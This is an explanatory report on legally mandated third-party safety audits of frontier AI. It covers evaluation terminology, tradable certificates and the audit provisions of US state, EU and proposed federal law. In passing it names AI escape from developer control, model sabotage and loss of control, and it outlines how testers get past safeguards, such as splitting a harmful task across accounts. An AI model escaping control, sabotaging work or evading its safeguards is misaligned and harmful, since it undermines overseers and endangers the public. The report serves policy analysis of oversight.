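# Mandated Third-Party Safety Evaluations of Frontier AI and Markets in Compliance Certificates

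## What is a mandated third-party evaluation?

A mandated third-party evaluation is a legally required examination of an artificial intelligence (AI) company, or of one of its models, by a body independent of the company. These evaluations apply to frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Such mandates are new and mostly not yet in force. In July 2026, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) counted only one AI law in the United States that requires third-party audits, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and that requirement doesn't begin until 2028. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill with sponsors from both parties, would create similar national requirements.

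Both texts define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Both also define the harm at issue, catastrophic risk, in nearly the same words, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. This covers the risk that a model will escape its developer's control, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or help someone make a biological or nuclear weapon, but not the risk that it will give one user wrong medical advice.

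### What an evaluator examines

A dangerous-capability test measures how much a model could help someone cause harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives an example from biology. Experts identify the bottlenecks in making a biological weapon, and testers then ask the model laboratory questions about those steps. A high score suggests that the model could help a novice get past the point where novices fail, but it may only reflect good general knowledge of microbiology, and a well-designed test has to distinguish between the two. Testers usually want a version of the model with few safeguards, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered.

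A safeguard test assumes the model has a dangerous capability and checks whether testers can get past the developer's safeguards to use it. Testers acting as attackers might ask the released product for weapon instructions in disguised form, or split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a private auditing industry, reports that academic researchers demonstrated the second technique before it appeared in real misuse. A model can show dangerous capabilities in a capability test and still be reasonably safe to release if its safeguards hold.

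A review of company practice examines records and interviews staff. It usually starts with the safety framework, the document in which a developer states how it will assess and limit catastrophic risk. If the framework promises a biology test before every release, a reviewer would ask for the test logs, compare their dates with the release date and interview whoever signed off. Real cases are scarce. The closest one Brundage and colleagues describe is a review by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, of Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by two of its Claude models. METR looked at the company's method, test results and descriptions of the safeguards. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture.

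Buck, a safety researcher at Redwood Research writing on the forum LessWrong, thinks people conflate two jobs in third-party evaluation: generating facts, for example by attacking a safeguard to see whether it breaks, and analysing evidence that somebody else, often the company, has produced. The skills seem very different, and Buck doubts that one organisation should do both, criticising *Frontier AI Auditing* for conflating them. The distinction matters when drafting a law, because a duty to "undergo an audit" could require a fresh attack on the model or a review of the company's paperwork, depending on the rest of the wording.

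### Five terms that people confuse

Bogen (2025) complained in *Assessing AI* that people often use "auditing", "evaluation", "red-teaming" (attacking a system to find its faults) and "assurance" interchangeably. Standards bodies, which have been checking consumer goods for far longer, define their terms more strictly. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes three steps. First, someone establishes the facts by testing, inspecting or auditing. Next, someone decides whether those facts show that the product meets the requirements. If they do, someone then issues a statement saying so, called an attestation. A test alone, however good the score, is not an attestation. The terms apply to AI roughly as follows.

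| Term | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A test of a model, or a review of its safeguards, that yields findings | A score on laboratory questions |
| Audit | A systematic check of records, systems and claims against a standard | Comparing test logs with the safety framework |
| Attestation | A statement that one named model or company met a requirement | "Model A met the standard in March" |
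| Accreditation | A formal finding that an evaluator is competent and impartial | A national body approves a testing laboratory |
| Licensing of the model | Government permission that a developer needs before training or release | A regulator withholds approval until a fault is fixed |

Accreditation, which approves evaluators, is easy to confuse with model licensing because legislators use the word "license" for both. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would have the Commerce Department license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that assess developers, but would not require a licence for the model itself. Under a similar bill in the New York State Legislature, a state office would accredit verifiers and could revoke their accreditation. The House bill does forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, but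 this requirement is closer to registration than licensing because the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts.

The word "audit" is used for two different evaluations. A compliance audit checks that a developer did what its own safety framework or the law requires. An adequacy assessment judges whether the framework, if followed, would hold risk to an acceptable level. The second is needed because a developer with an undemanding framework can pass a compliance audit every year. Carnahan and Phelps illustrate the general problem with a coffee pot. A standard that covers only the cord gives no confidence in the pot's electrical safety, since the heating element might be faulty. The House bill separates the two evaluations, with a compliance audit for large developers and an adequacy assessment by an IVO for the very largest.

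### Why outsiders

A developer knows how it trained a model, which tests it ran and which results it left out. Outsiders mostly rely on public information, which, as Brundage and colleagues point out, rarely shows the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened a bad result. Publishing everything would help attackers, because a full account of a model's biology safeguards, for example, would also show how to break them. An independent examiner can see the secret material and publish only a conclusion, but the public must then trust the examiner. Buck calls this practice "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as an insult.

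Secrecy matters more because developers have strong reasons not to report results that count against them. A favourable result lets a company release sooner and sell more, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow a test or sign off early to meet a launch date. Most of the harm from a mistake would fall on other people. A pathogen engineered with the help of a company's model would kill people who had never used the model, yet the company can lose no more than it owns. So even honest and well-informed managers will tend to spend less on testing than the public would want if they weigh only the company's own gains and losses.

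This is an argument about incentives, and there is little direct evidence for it from AI. Brundage and colleagues cite testing before release by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found safety problems that developers then fixed. These cases show that outsiders can find faults worth fixing, but the companies took part voluntarily, so the cases are weak evidence about what a hired examiner would find at a company that did not want to be evaluated. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the paper, and these organizations evaluate models themselves, so they have some stake in the demand for evaluation.

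The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, is less enthusiastic about the idea. It accepts that outside assessors bring independence and rare expertise, but says they can only complement internal teams, who know the systems best, not replace them. It adds that assessors' results are hard to compare because the field lacks technical standards, and that few organisations can do the work well. Brundage and colleagues agree that capacity is limited, and estimate that the specialised workforce for frontier safety evaluation is probably a few hundred full-time people.

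In today's voluntary evaluations, a developer decides whether to take part and negotiates the conditions in a confidential contract, and an evaluator who wants access to the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had standing relationships with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent. Evaluation takes time and money, so a company that submits to it can lose ground to one that does not. A law that binds every large developer removes that disadvantage. But Brundage and colleagues concede that a badly set threshold could keep small firms from launching products, and that a sudden rise in legally required audits could reward auditors who churn out cheap reports.

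### Attestations and tradable certificates

The result of an evaluation can take two different legal forms. One is an attestation, which the international standard reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation* defines as the issue of a statement, following a decision, that something has fulfilled specified requirements. The statement applies only to the thing evaluated, so if Model A met the standard in March, its maker cannot sell that fact to the maker of Model B. The statement may not even apply to the next version of Model A, because developers change their systems constantly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

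A tradable compliance certificate is a numbered unit that proves part of a legal obligation was met, and its holder can sell it. The best-known examples come from renewable energy law. A wind farm earns a certificate for each megawatt-hour it generates, and an electricity supplier that generated none of that power can buy the certificate and count it towards its own quota. This works because legislators wanted more renewable power in total and cared little about who generated it.

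Under the same arrangement in AI, developer B could meet its duty with a certificate from testing developer A's model. The certificate would be evidence that somebody did a certain amount of evaluation work, but it would prove nothing about B's model. How serious this defect is depends on the law's purpose. If the law is meant to assure the public about each model before release, trading defeats it. Trading might do no harm if the aim is to get a certain volume of good evaluation work paid for, provided that the units measure good work and not just the number of reports.

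Standards bodies use "certification" to mean a third party's attestation about a product, process or person, according to StandardsPortal's *Conformity assessment approaches*. A certificate in this sense therefore stays with whatever it describes.

AI legislation has so far relied on attestations and reports. The Illinois General Assembly requires an audit that ends in a report on one developer, with the lead auditor's signature certifying the results. The compliance audit in the U.S. House of Representatives bill ends the same way, and the IVO's report under that bill would also cover only the developer that hired it. A second company could not buy any of these documents to meet its own duty.

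### The actors and the choices

A mandate involves five parties. The legislature creates the duty. A regulator sets the detailed requirements, may approve the evaluators and receives at least some of their reports. The evaluator examines the developer. The developer gives the evaluator access to its systems and, in current designs, also chooses and pays the evaluator. The public usually gets a redacted copy of the report. It therefore matters a great deal whom the evaluator reports to. The Illinois auditor reports to the developer, which then publishes a redacted version, whereas an IVO under the House bill would send its report to the regulator and the developer at the same time.

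A law that mandates evaluations has to define whom it covers. Brundage and colleagues would define frontier AI by performance, as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Legislators prefer thresholds based on computing power and money, which are easier to measure and let a company know in advance whether the law applies to it. These proxies become less accurate over time. Developers now get a good deal of extra performance by letting a trained model compute for longer on each question, and a threshold for training compute doesn't capture that gain.

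The law must also specify what the evaluator examines, which could include the model, the safeguards, the company's conduct and the adequacy of its framework. A broad duty needs more kinds of expertise than most evaluators have. Deciding who may do the work is also difficult. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considered accrediting assurance firms to guarantee quality but concluded that the market was not yet mature enough. The money can come from the developer, insurers, an industry levy or a fund run by the regulator, and whoever pays may gain some influence over the result. The law must also settle who sees the findings. Full publication can expose trade secrets and weak points in the safeguards, while heavy redaction leaves the public with little new information.

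Finally, the law must define what counts as failure and attach a consequence to it. A developer might never hire an auditor, its auditor might find that it broke its own framework, or an assessor might judge the framework too weak even though the developer followed it. For these different faults, a legislature could require anything from publication of the finding to a fine, an order to correct the problem or a bar on release. If publication is the only consequence, the pressure to improve has to come from customers, investors and the courts.

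## What do the laws already passed require?

In December 2026, Illinois was still the only US state that required audits. California and Connecticut had passed laws to approve or regulate evaluators, but those laws did not require developers to use one. In the European Union, developers that signed a code of practice had promised to use external evaluators, with some exceptions. California and New York required developers to disclose their safety practices, but not to have them checked by outsiders.

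### Disclosure without an audit

The model for the American laws is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which the governor approved in September 2025. A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can report that and still comply with the law.

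New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows much the same pattern. The law firm DLA Piper considers the California, New York and Illinois laws very similar in scope and substance, apart from Illinois's audit requirement. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) also finds no equivalent requirement in California or New York.

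Disclosure lets outsiders compare frameworks and notice when a company weakens one. But they can't check a reported result against the test logs, so a materially false statement, though illegal, may go unnoticed.

Lawyers disagree about how well the state laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them substantially harmonised and argues that they amount to a national standard in practice, because developers will operate the same models in these states as everywhere else. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork instead. The disclosure rules look closer to harmonised, since Illinois copied most of its text from California. The main difference is Illinois's audit requirement, which will have effects beyond the state because a developer normally has one framework for the whole company.

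### The Illinois audit

Under the law passed by the Illinois General Assembly, any company that trains a frontier model must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious safety incidents to the state. Only large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory that belongs to a big technology group would therefore need an audit, but an independent startup with $100 million in revenue would not, regardless of how dangerous its model was.

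The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028. A company that becomes large after that date has 90 days before the audit duty applies. Because both duties start on the same day, an auditor hired in early 2028 will have little conduct to examine under Illinois law, although most affected companies will already have frameworks because of SB 53. The developer must retain an auditor every year, but the act sets no deadline for finishing the report, so the first public reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

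The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act, which covers the framework, the reports on new models, the ban on false statements, and the summaries that a developer must send the state about risks from using its models internally. The framework must address ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the company treats a capability as dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, and the security of model weights (the numerical parameters that a thief could copy to run the model). Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the audit doesn't cover them, except to check that the framework describes how the company identifies and responds to incidents.

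In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, describe the method used, and list the people involved and any conflicts of interest. The broadest requirement is a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the developer has named and empowered senior staff to carry out its safety duties. Under this requirement, an auditor could report that a head of safety has no real power to delay a launch, even if the developer has broken no specific promise.

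The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes. To protect secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The act doesn't mention access to the model. An auditor who wanted to repeat a dangerous-capability test would have to argue that the model counts as necessary material, and the developer could answer that a compliance check requires only the records.

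#### Who may audit

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. These rules exclude an auditor that owns shares in the developer. It's less clear whether they exclude an auditor that earns consulting fees from the developer, because the act doesn't define "financial interest". The act also sets no limit on how many years the same auditor can serve, and no waiting period before an auditor's employee can take a job at the developer.

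An auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by contracting with such specialists, if it has done so before. No state body approves auditors in advance. Audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but those standards were developed for financial accounts, and the Frontier Model Forum's complaint that technical standards are missing applies here. The first few auditors will probably decide much of what an audit involves.

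#### Who sees the report

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may redact passages where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. It must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

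State officials can request the audit report, but the relevant clause grants access "with redactions". Read literally, this lets a developer withhold from the state whatever it may withhold from the public. Only the company and its auditor would then read the full text, unless the attorney general obtained it by other means, such as a lawsuit. However, a different clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom of information requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to hold some.

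### How a weak framework can pass

Suppose two developers give their new models the same 100 questions about laboratory work, and both models answer 80 correctly. The cautious developer has promised to add stronger safeguards if a model scores above 60, and to have outside testers attack those safeguards before release. The lax developer has set its threshold at 95. The cautious developer adds the safeguards but releases its model a week before the outside testers finish. The lax developer releases its model without extra safeguards.

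An auditor who checks each company against its own framework would report a deviation at the cautious developer and none at the lax one, even though the lax developer's model is more dangerous to release. The lax developer ran the test it promised, recorded the score and correctly found that the score was below the trigger.

Illinois doesn't restrict where a company sets its thresholds. The company's framework must describe how it defines them, but a very high threshold meets that requirement as well as a low one. The company must also describe its approach to incorporating national and international standards, but it doesn't have to adopt any particular one. The auditor can recommend improvements only to the policies and processes for ensuring compliance. A company can raise its threshold from 60 to 95 halfway through the year if it publishes the new framework and a justification within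 30 days. An auditor would then measure its later conduct against the new threshold.

This gives a company some reason to promise little or to promise vaguely, since an auditor can hardly find a deviation from a commitment to act "where appropriate". Publication discourages such promises, because journalists, customers and rival companies can compare two developers' frameworks and ask why one tolerates a score that the other does not. That pressure may be enough to prevent the most obvious abuses, but it depends on outsiders who understand the thresholds. If they miss a problem, the Illinois act has no adequacy assessment as a backup.

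### External evaluators in the European Union

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 applies to general-purpose models offered on the EU market, wherever the developer has its headquarters. Its strictest duties concern models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act also has no revenue test, so it can reach a small company that the Illinois audit would not cover.

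Developers of these models must evaluate them with standardised protocols, attack them to look for weaknesses, and assess and reduce the systemic risks they find. The binding articles don't require an outsider to do any of this. The preamble refers to internal or independent external testing, as appropriate, which leaves the choice largely to the developer.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2024 and 2025 to show how developers could meet their duties under the Act, contains a firmer commitment. Developers that sign its Safety and Security chapter agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own testing. The chapter specifies four such risks: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.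 Evaluators need expertise in the risk they test for and enough security to protect what they learn. The Illinois auditor, by contrast, checks what the company did and may never examine the model.

A developer can skip the external evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already gone through the process. Roughly, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks and have no known difference that would raise the risk. This makes sense for a minor update, but the developer itself makes the comparison. The second is when the developer has searched early and still failed to appoint a qualified evaluator. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a reasonable search. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Brundage and colleagues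 estimate that the field has only a few hundred specialists, so companies could plausibly need this second exception quite often.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act binds companies whether or not they sign. A signatory can rely on the code to show that it complies. A company that doesn't sign must show the European Commission that it complies by some other adequate means, which need not include external evaluators. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. For a company that signs, outside evaluation becomes close to a legal duty, because the Commission can judge the company's compliance with the Act by whether it follows the code.

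External evaluators' reports go to the Commission's AI Office with the developer's own report on the model. The public may get only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The Illinois law is stricter about publication because it requires it after every audit, even if the redactions are heavy.

The EU also has a scientific panel of independent experts, which advises the AI Office. The panel doesn't examine each model before release, but if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the Commission a "qualified alert". The Commission can then evaluate the model and appoint independent experts, including panel members, to carry out the evaluation. These experts would work for the regulator, not the developer. The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed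 a year later.

### Approved evaluators and registered auditors in California

On 9 September 2026, California's governor approved two laws concerning evaluators. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating independent verification organisations. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks, has enough technical staff and is free from control by the companies it assesses. A designated organisation may charge those companies market rates, but its fee can't depend on the result.

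The statute explicitly allows anyone to develop or operate an AI system in California without hiring an IVO or undergoing an audit. Designated IVOs must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their own methods, governance and funding, but not on what they found at any company. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so developers will have a say in the standards for their own evaluators.

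Earlier versions of the bill gave developers a much better reason to take part. A bill-tracking site's summary, LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, describes a legal presumption that could have protected developers when certified models were involved in civil suits. An injured person has to overcome such a presumption before a court will find the developer at fault. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, as the bill's source, and describes a January 2026 version that would have created a dedicated state commission. Another version, in the California State Assembly's *SB 813*, included assessments against an "advanced safety standard". The enacted law has none of these features.

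A provision about evidence now replaces the presumption. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified by the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A developer can tell the court that it had an audit, and the plaintiff can reply that the audit was shallow or out of date. Courts usually consider relevant evidence anyway, so the provision probably gives developers little new. It leaves them with only indirect reasons to hire an IVO, such as reassuring customers or preparing for a later mandate.

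From 1 January 2029, the companion law bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The definition isn't limited to frontier models, so an auditor who checks a hiring tool may also have to register. A safety test with no connection to legal compliance seems to fall outside the definition.

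To register, an auditor files its contact details, any accreditations, the California laws under which it works, a short description of its services and its standard operating procedure, but it doesn't have to pass an examination. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, but must state publicly that registration is not an endorsement. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, overstates what the registry does when it describes the two California laws as creating a licensing process for IVOs. Designation under SB 813 comes closer to accreditation, but an auditor can work without it.

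AB 1405's conduct rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. An auditor can't evaluate its own work, such as a safety process it designed for the client. A firm can't assign someone to an audit if they had material responsibility for its subject at the client in the previous 12 months. Auditors can't seek or accept a job with the client while they are taking part in the audit, but they can once their part ends. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards. Licensed accountants and their firms satisfy the independence and reporting rules by following their profession's standards, which should make it easier for accounting firms to enter the market.

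California's AB 1405 requires an audit report to describe the limits of the work, including material gaps in the evidence or access available. The same requirement would be useful in Illinois, where a developer can restrict how an auditor handles documents. But the auditor gives the report to the client, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it. The auditor must keep the report and its supporting documents for at least ten years.

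SB 53 requires no audit, so California has set rules for frontier safety auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire any. In MLex (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, calls the new laws a first step towards future audit requirements and predicts that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit". But Illinois audits begin a year before California's registry does, and an auditor that checks only Illinois law may never have to register in California. Virginia's legislature has ordered a study of how to license AI auditors, the Transparency Coalition reports.

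### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut is running a temporary pilot of IVOs. Accounts of the pilot cite different bills because legislators passed it twice in one session. It first appeared in section 33 of SB 5, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), which also protects whistleblowers at frontier developers. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) explains that HB 5222 replaced that section with a similar one. The current law is therefore section 47 of HB 5222, which became the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026).

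From 1 October 2027, the state's Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five IVOs to verify AI models in a pilot that ends on 31 March 2031. The pilot covers harms such as personal injury, property damage and loss of data privacy, and has no threshold for computing power or revenue. No developer has to take part. The pilot's scale will depend on the budget, because the department must run it within its available appropriations.

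Each applicant has to name the risks it will verify against, propose an acceptable level for each, and propose ways to measure whether models stay within that level. This is closer to an adequacy assessment than to the Illinois audit. But a private body drafts the definition of acceptable risk, and a lenient IVO could do what the lax developer did in the example above. The department's main defence is to refuse approval. It can also revoke an approval later, for instance if a verified model causes the kind of harm the IVO claimed to prevent and the harm exposes a serious flaw in the IVO's methods.

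An IVO must have a procedure for reassessing a model, and suspending its verification if necessary, when the developer makes a material change to its training data, intended use or deployment setting. This partly addresses Brundage and colleagues' concern about conclusions going out of date, though the developer and the IVO will still have to agree on which changes are material.

Connecticut, like California, gives verified developers some evidence to show a court but no immunity. A developer can cite its verification only when a private party sues for injury or property damage, and only if the harm falls within the scope that the state approved. Verification is inadmissible in enforcement actions by the attorney general and state agencies. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research reads the act as barring developers from citing verification even in private suits if they behaved recklessly,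 misled the IVO or failed to make a correction that the IVO required.

The department must evaluate the pilot, with help from a policy institute at the University of Connecticut, by the end of 2028, only 15 months after the pilot starts. The evaluators can check how many companies joined and whether IVOs met their own targets. They are unlikely to learn much about rare, severe harms, because a year without a disaster would be most likely whether or not the verification worked.

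The main differences between the enacted laws, and the EU code, are as follows.

| Law or code | Companies covered | Subject of outside examination | Evaluator | What the public gets | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with the fullest duties for large ones | None required | None required | Framework and model reports | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | None required | None required | Similar to SB 53 | January 2027 |
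| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Compliance with the developer's own framework and its disclosure duties | Auditor that the developer hires | Summary and redacted audit report | January 2028 for audits |
| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | The model itself, with exceptions | External evaluator that the developer appoints | A summary, where necessary | August 2025 for the underlying duties |
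| California SB 813 | Volunteers | Risks of an AI system or model | IVO that the state designates | Criteria for designation | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors, not developers | Controls needed to comply with state law | Registered auditor | Register of auditors, not their reports | January 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Volunteers | The model, against risk levels that the IVO proposes | Up to five IVOs that the state approves | Participation must be transparent, in a form the act leaves open | October 2027 |

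## What would the bills before the US Congress add?

The FRONTIER Act, the main frontier safety bill in Congress, would require a yearly compliance audit like the one in Illinois. It would also require an adequacy assessment, which Illinois does not, but only for the biggest companies. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925. House records list six sponsors, three from each party. Congress had not passed the bill by early December, and Trahan was rewriting it. Her office had published only a summary of the changes, so the July text was the latest full version.

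### Three tiers of developer

The House bill sets developers' duties by their size. Any company that has trained, or started to train, a model above the computing threshold is a frontier developer. It must publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents. A frontier developer counts as large if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months, and as very large if those figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. These totals include affiliates, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

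Illinois bases its audit requirement only on revenue, so a startup that had earned $100 million and spent $2 billion on training would be exempt there but would need an audit under the House bill. Spending is probably the better guide to how powerful a company's models are, since a laboratory can train a very capable model before it sells much. But the House bill covers only companies that meet both a revenue and a spending threshold, so a laboratory that had spent $20 billion and sold nothing would be exempt from both audits.

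The bill lets Commerce raise any of these thresholds but not lower them. That restriction makes sense if training keeps getting more expensive, but less so if better algorithms let a smaller company train a dangerous model with less computing power.

### The yearly compliance audit

A large developer would have to hire an auditor every year to check that it followed its own framework. Most of this clause repeats the Illinois text, including the bans on financial interests and on fees that depend on the result. The auditor would not need a licence. The bill grants access to staff and systems as well as records, which gives an auditor a better claim to test the model itself than the Illinois wording does. However, the federal audit covers only the framework. The Illinois auditor also checks the company's reports on new models and whether its statements are true.

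The bill would also give regulators some control over what a framework contains. Within 180 days of enactment, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks. Illinois has nothing similar. The bill doesn't require the under secretary to set a score above which every developer must add safeguards, though such a rule would catch the lax developer that set its own trigger at 95 out of 100. The minimum requirements only have to address a list of topics, including how the company identifies its thresholds, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the rulemaking power as narrow. An under secretary could comply by making every framework state a threshold, without limiting how high it may be.

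It's unclear whether officials would see the whole audit report, because one clause gives them a redacted copy, while another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the under secretary an unredacted version.

### The adequacy assessment

Very large developers would also have to retain an IVO to continually assess their frameworks, governance, monitoring and safeguards, as well as the risks from models they use only internally. The IVO would judge whether these measures achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

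This is a cost-benefit test, and there is no agreed way to weigh the two sides. If a model had a one-in-10,000 chance each year of helping to cause an attack that kills a million people, the average toll would be 100 deaths a year. An IVO would have to weigh those deaths against benefits such as faster drug discovery. Its estimates of both the risk and the benefit would be guesses, so two competent IVOs could easily reach opposite verdicts from the same test results. The definition also allows a very useful model to carry more risk than a less useful one, even if most of the people at risk never use either.

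The IVO decides how often to report, but it must do so at least every six months. After each report, the developer has 14 days to describe how it will carry out the recommended corrections, and the IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the plan is adequate. If the IVO concludes that new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, it must report this within seven days, which should help keep assessments up to date. The under secretary can also order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings, which could expose a careless IVO. Unlike the compliance audit, the adequacy assessment comes with a clear right for federal officials to see the full report and the material behind it.

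No clause directly orders a developer to make the corrections. The fines, up to $1 million per violation per day, are for failures such as not hiring an IVO, refusing it access or misrepresenting what the company has done. Commerce's regulations must cover when correction is mandatory, so a later rule could require it. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must also alert the commerce secretary, who could restrict the model. Without such a rule or finding, a developer could publish a report describing its safeguards as inadequate and leave them unchanged.

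### How IVOs would get and lose a licence

To get a licence, an IVO would submit a plan that sets out its tests and methods, how it will keep them current, how it will check corrections, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The under secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate "to ensure" that the models it assesses reach the acceptable level.

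Nobody could meet a strict reading of that second condition. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Most under secretaries would presumably read the clause leniently, but a reluctant one could use it to refuse every license. The duty to hire an IVO would then never start, because it begins up to a year after Commerce licenses the first IVO with capacity to take on the work.

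The under secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if its plan was misleading, if it departs from the plan in a way that impairs its work, if it loses its independence, or if its methods become obsolete. An IVO also loses its licence if models it verified fall short of the acceptable level, unless it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This exception gives an IVO a good reason to put every weakness it finds in writing, even if the client would rather it didn't, but it might also lead IVOs to fill their reports with trivial findings.

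The bill leaves most of the conflict-of-interest rules to the under secretary. Those rules must require IVOs to report their funding sources and audit the independence of their own staff and leaders, and the lead assessor must certify each report as free of conflicts. But the developer chooses its IVO, and an IVO might earn all its income from the companies it assesses. The bill doesn't explain how such an IVO could count as independent of the industry. Its ban on fees that depend on the result appears only in the clause on compliance audits, so Commerce would have to extend it to cover IVOs.

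A licensed IVO, unlike a compliance auditor, would have broad immunity from lawsuits if a model it assessed caused a catastrophe. The only exception would be for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, and an IVO that met its obligations and followed the regulations couldn't be guilty of that. Some protection is probably necessary, because few firms would accept work in which one mistake could cost more than $1 billion. But with this much immunity, fear of losing the licence, more than fear of being sued, would have to keep IVOs careful.

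The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, would review the IVO market every year. It would count the licensed IVOs, compare their capacity with demand, look for barriers to entry and judge how independent the IVOs are. It wouldn't have to check the quality of their assessments. The first review would be due within a year of enactment, when IVOs would have been working for a few months at most.

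### Overriding state law

The July bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency, third-party auditing and verification, or incident reporting. The ban would cover only obligations limited to catastrophic risk or closely tied to it. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the targets. States could still pass general laws, regulate how people use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. California's register of auditors would probably survive because it regulates auditors rather than developers. Most of the voluntary schemes in California and Connecticut would probably survive too.

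The bill's override of state law would cover AI model developers of any size, while its audit requirement would apply only to large frontier developers. A state therefore couldn't require a catastrophic-risk audit of a company too small for the federal one. The override would also take effect immediately. If the bill became law in mid-2027, it would cancel the Illinois audits due in 2028, and the first federal audits would come around mid-2028.

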